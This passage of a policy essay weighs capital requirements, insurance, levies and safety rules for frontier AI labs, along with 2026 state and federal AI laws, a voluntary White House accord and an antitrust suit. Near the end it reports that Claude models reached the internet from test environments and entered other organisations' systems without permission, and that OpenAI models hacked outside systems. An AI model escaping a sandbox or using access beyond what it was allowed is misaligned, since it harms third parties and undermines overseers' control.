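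A levy can also charge labs for the risk of extinction. No ordinary insurer would cover that risk, because nobody would be left to make a claim. The government couldn't pay out either, but it would collect the levy in advance. Suppose officials valued each of 340 million American lives at $10 million. A yearly extinction risk of one in 100,000 would justify a yearly fee of $34 billion, most of the example lab's revenue, while a risk of one in a million would justify $3.4 billion. Such a fee could change a lab's behaviour, but its size would depend almost entirely on a probability that experts cannot check.

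### Direct safety rules

A law could require the safeguard. Both labs would then spend $2 billion, and neither could win customers by leaving it out. Officials could set this rule without knowing the exact risk, as long as they were confident that the safeguard reduced the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by more than 0.2 percentage points, because it would then prevent more harm than it cost.

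Ghaffary (2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*) reported in October that Anthropic had presented members of Congress with its own draft bill on AI safety and security. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that governments start by requiring labs to test their systems, undergo audits and report harm. They regret that the United States waited until 2022 to pass a broad law on reporting cyberattacks, after years of expecting insurers to collect the information.

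A rule works only if breaking it costs more than following it. Schwarcz and Wolff note that California's AI safety law caps penalties at $1 million, even for a catastrophe. A lab would not spend $2 billion to avoid a $1 million fine. A regulator would need much larger penalties or the power to stop a release.

Rules also don't make labs pay for the danger that remains. Once both labs had the safeguard, each would still impose $5 billion of expected harm a year on outsiders and pay for only a tenth of it. Neither would have a financial reason to invent a better safeguard than the law required, whereas a well-designed levy would reward a lab that did. Friedman also warns that rules can quickly become outdated. A law that covered only models above a certain size would miss smaller ones that later became just as dangerous.

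Insurance can help officials find out which rules are worth having. Car insurers supported airbags before the government required them, and Trout thinks private insurers could test measures that regulators might later adopt. But if lawmakers left all the oversight to insurers, the government might never hire the experts it needed to check them.

### The options side by side

The savings below include the $0.5 billion in expected damages that the safeguard already saves a lab. Under the levy in the table, the lab is still liable for damages up to the amount it can pay.

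| Option | Yearly saving from the $2 billion safeguard | Money for victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe | Information needed | Effect on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of $400 billion | $2 billion | Up to $400 billion | Safeguard's effect on risk, to set the sum | No extra incentive |
| $100 billion insurance policy | $1 billion if the premium reflects the safeguard | Up to $200 billion | Each lab's risk | Only through the insurer's conditions |
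| Mutual with the same policy | $1 billion if the premium reflects the safeguard | Up to $200 billion, if members can pay | Each member's risk | Only through the mutual's standards |
| Shared liability among five labs | $0.5 billion for the lab and for each rival | Up to $500 billion | Who caused the harm, and rivals' precautions | Only through agreements between labs |
| $500 million catastrophe bond | About $0.5 billion | About $100.5 billion | Each lab's risk, and a clear definition of disaster | Little |
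| Punitive damages for near misses | Up to $5 billion, or about $0.7 billion within usual legal limits | Whatever the lab has left | How often near misses become catastrophes | Helps if a near miss comes first |
| Levy on full expected harm | $5 billion | $100 billion from the lab, plus what the state pays | Each lab's risk and the cost of the harm | Can charge for it in advance |
| Direct rule | $0.5 billion, but the lab must buy it anyway | Up to $100 billion | Whether the safeguard is worth its cost | Helps if officials act in time |

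## Would a requirement survive competition between companies and countries?

Capital requirements, insurance and levies work only on labs that can't avoid them. A requirement strict enough to change a lab's behaviour could also shut small developers out of the market, push dangerous work towards companies and countries it doesn't cover, or give the largest labs a reason to lobby to have most of it removed.

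### Fewer and larger labs

Safety rules can protect established companies, because a small rival finds it harder to pay for lawyers and auditors. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) doubts that this matters much at the frontier, where a model already costs billions of dollars in computing power. The argument is convincing for audits and tests but not for a capital requirement, because a start-up would have to raise the whole sum before it sold anything.

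Whether fewer labs would be safer depends partly on how a catastrophe starts. If five labs each have a 1% yearly chance of losing control of a model during development, the chance that at least one does is 4.9% a year. Closing two labs would cut that chance to 3.0%, but might do little to prevent misuse, since criminals could switch to another lab's model.

Labs may also race less when there are fewer of them. In Gan's model, the reduction in danger needed for a lab to accept a month's delay is 4.3% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 16.3% with five, if the reward for a head start stays the same. In another version of the model, where each extra lab adds its own danger, each lab may slow down as others enter, but the total danger still rises. However, in Polborn's model, adding competitors makes each of them less reckless.

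Concentration creates risks that these models leave out. A government would be under much more pressure to rescue a failing frontier lab if it had two such labs rather than five, and investors would know this. If most hospitals and banks used the same model, one flaw could affect them all at once. Because theory is so divided, a requirement's effect on concentration is a weak argument for or against it.

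Lawmakers usually protect small companies with a size threshold. California and New York, for example, impose their main duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Thomas suggests using computing power, revenue and research spending to decide which labs a rule should cover.

A capital requirement that applied only above a revenue threshold would exempt the companies it would affect most. The Texas bonding rule worked largely by driving out small drillers with bad records, while the largest drillers hardly changed. A start-up that earns $10 million a year and publishes a model that could help someone make a weapon resembles those small drillers. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that start-up and still spare most small companies, because few of them build anything so dangerous.

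A single cut-off also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If a $50 billion capital requirement began at $500 million of revenue, and holding that capital cost 3% a year, a lab just below the cut-off would incur $1.5 billion a year in costs by earning one more dollar. A requirement that rose gradually with revenue would avoid this.

### Subsidiaries, foreign labs and downloadable models

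Barclays in 2010 and Deutsche Bank in 2012 restructured their American businesses so that their main American holding companies escaped stricter capital rules. The Federal Reserve responded in 2014 by making foreign banks with large American operations put nearly all their American subsidiaries under one holding company with its own capital. An AI rule could similarly apply to a whole corporate group, but it would need to do so from the start, because the Federal Reserve took more than three years to respond to Barclays, and a frontier lab can release several generations of models in that time.

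Downloadable models are harder to control. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the report's examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

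If a requirement raised the price of American models, more customers would probably switch to foreign ones. The price increase would depend heavily on the size of the requirement. In the two-lab example, each lab earns $40 billion a year. A lab that held $50 billion in idle capital at a yearly cost of 3% would have to raise its prices by 3.75% to cover that cost. With $400 billion at 6%, it would have to raise them by 60%. Leike thought that a 10% difference could lose a company many of its customers, so the larger requirement would be very hard to sustain while foreign rivals were exempt.

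The chairs' proposals would mainly protect the organisations that use the models. A power company that avoids a Chinese model is safe from that model's hidden faults, but a criminal can still download the model and use it to attack the company. An American open model would create the same danger, and its maker could not recall it either.

A requirement could still reach part of this market. An American developer could have to post money before publishing a model's weights, as a mining company must before it digs. The state could not safely return the money after a few years, because people may keep using copies indefinitely. For a Chinese model, the law could place the requirement on the American business or cloud provider that runs it, since American courts can reach that company's assets much more easily than a Chinese lab's. That would give customers a reason to prefer safer models, but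 it would not affect a criminal running a copy at home.

### The law in December 2026

Four laws now cover the leading labs or soon will.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
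| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act | In force since 2024, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Test the most powerful models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents |

None of these duties requires a lab to hold capital, post assets or carry insurance. The EU act does require liability insurance from the private bodies that certify some high-risk AI systems. New York placed its new AI oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. So the state has officials who know how to check a company's capital, though New York's act doesn't require them to check a lab's.

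Illinois comes closest to providing the information a capital requirement would need. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the state's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. If an auditor confirmed that a safeguard was running on every copy of a model, a regulator could base a risk weight on that kind of fact.

The penalties differ widely. New York can fine a lab up to $1 million for a first violation. CGTN (2026) contrasts the EU's binding rules with the US government's voluntary approach. The EU act allows fines of up to 3% of a general-purpose model provider's worldwide revenue. For a lab with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, less than the $2 billion cost of the safeguard. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, which is a greater threat than the fine.

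### Lobbying and Anthropic's draft bill

A federal rule has already been weakened before it was adopted. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft executive order from May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review advanced models before release. The version President Trump signed in June allows 30. A consultant cited by PPC Land says Trump put off signing the stricter draft after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks. Newsday adds that Trump had worried about weakening America's technological lead, and that participation is voluntary for developers. Company lobbying and rivalry between countries could each explain the change, and they probably reinforced each other.

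Labs would have far more reason to fight a capital requirement. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that a rival political group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year to elect supporters of lighter regulation. If five labs each faced a $1.5 billion yearly cost, spending $125 million would pay for itself within a year by lowering the requirement's chance of passing by just 1.7 percentage points. The strangers a requirement would protect can't raise money to defend it, because they don't know they are the ones it would protect.

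Even a lab that campaigns for regulation may want rules that suit it. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Trump wanted a federal law to override state laws. On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers.

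Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). These thresholds are low enough to include any catastrophe considered here. The word "imminent" could be a bigger obstacle, because a judge might not apply it to a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, even though the expected harm is $10 billion a year, ten times the damage threshold.

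Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or of independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

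The draft would require outside evaluators to assess labs, but the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. Banking had a similar problem before 2008, because the companies that issued mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities.

Hashim says the draft has good provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research, and suggests that Anthropic was protecting itself from a hostile administration. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, but that doesn't explain why the judge should hear about only one side of the harm. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has promised changes and that its head of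 federal affairs admitted the language on overriding state laws was not precise enough.

The draft and most versions of the FRONTIER Act, the main alternative in the House, would override the California, New York and Illinois laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws, and Trahan decided to act because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Hashim considers the FRONTIER Act stronger because it would license evaluators. But either bill might prevent states from later requiring capital or insurance for catastrophic AI risk.

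The Senate has been working on its own bill. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who thought a proposal from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance before 2027.

### Restraining every lab at once

A rule that binds every lab removes the fear of losing customers to a less cautious rival. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing the development of more capable AI so that safety research and public institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require.

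Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. They have a point, because a leading lab gains if the law stops others from catching up. Still, a rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public, and a pacing rule could apply only to the most capable models, leaving smaller developers free to catch up.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence. Five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) develop AI models, and the sixth, Nvidia, designs the chips they run on. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring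 works, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

The accord creates no legal duties and, as Gan notes, sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves open turning the measures into law later.

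The companies have since agreed to a timetable. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by 31 December they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting. On 6 December the commitments were still voluntary, and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

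Several signatories had recently disclosed testing incidents that showed why outside checks might be useful. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents too. Some proposals would make labs pay for near misses like these, before a catastrophe. Under the accord, a lab should fix the fault but faces no penalty.

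An internal safety team also achieves little if managers ignore it. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The independent auditors and board committees could help if someone can make a lab act on what they find.

### The antitrust suit

Labs that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

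The labs have a reasonable defence if all they did was support a slowdown in public. American law generally lets competitors jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would limit competition. In 2007 the Supreme Court also held that a lawsuit accusing competitors of colluding can go ahead only if it alleges facts, beyond similar behaviour, that suggest an agreement.

A private deal to delay models would be much riskier legally. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding, so a lab could not count on a court to accept safety as a defense for an agreed slowdown. In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption for AI labs but welcomed guidance from regulators.

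A capital requirement set by law largely avoids the problem, because a company that obeys a statute has not conspired with its rivals. Thomas proposes a related solution, that Congress require every large lab to join an industry body that would write binding safety rules under the supervision of a new federal agency. The model is FINRA, which regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and can fine or bar them from the business. FINRA already checks that brokers hold the minimum capital that federal rules require, so a similar body could do the same for labs.

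Such a body could update its rules faster than Congress and pay salaries high enough to attract experts. But it might have only about a dozen members, each with a seat on the board, and they would help decide how much of their own money to put at risk. Thomas relies on independent directors and the agency's final say to prevent the members from setting the sum too low.

### Access to a large market

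Even without an international agreement like the Basel accord, a country can avoid putting its own labs at much of a disadvantage by applying its rule to every company that sells there, wherever the company is based. The EU's AI Act already works this way.

The United States has used the same method with foreign shipping companies. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which followed the Exxon Valdez spill, companies must show that they could pay for a spill, up to a set limit, before their large ships use American ports, whatever flag the ships fly. Shipowners warned that tankers would stop coming, and the mutual insurers that cover most of the world's ships refused to provide the guarantees. New companies provided them instead, and the tankers kept arriving.

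Whether a lab would accept such a condition depends on the size of the market and the cost of the rule. Suppose a lab with $40 billion in revenue makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar, and a country requires the $2 billion safeguard on every copy of the lab's model worldwide. Complying is more profitable than leaving if the country provides more than 12.5% of the lab's revenue.

| Requirement | Yearly cost to the lab | Share of the lab's revenue a country needs |
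|---|---|---|
| The $2 billion safeguard | $2 billion | 12.5% |
| $400 billion of capital, at a cost of 1% | $4 billion | 25% |
| $400 billion of capital, at a cost of 6% | $24 billion | No share is enough |

In the last row, the requirement costs more than the lab's $16 billion profit, so the lab would leave any market that imposed it. A large market could therefore enforce a safeguard, or a moderate surcharge for not having it, much more easily than it could impose the sum needed to make owners buy the safeguard unprompted. Smaller countries may not be free to do even that, since Trump threatened in 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

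The law professor Anu Bradford, who named the worldwide influence of European rules the "Brussels effect", argues that this influence depends on companies finding it impractical to make a different version of a product for each market. A lab can't cheaply train a second frontier model for Europe, but it can easily switch off a filter for customers elsewhere. An epidemic that began with one of those customers could still reach Europe. The rule would therefore have to cover every copy of the model, whereas the tanker rule only had to cover spills in American waters.

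Market access gives a country little influence over a foreign lab that publishes its weights for free or keeps a dangerous model for its own research. The United States can also restrict exports of the advanced chips that such labs need. That may slow a foreign lab, but it gives the lab no reason to be more careful unless the government makes access to chips conditional on safety.
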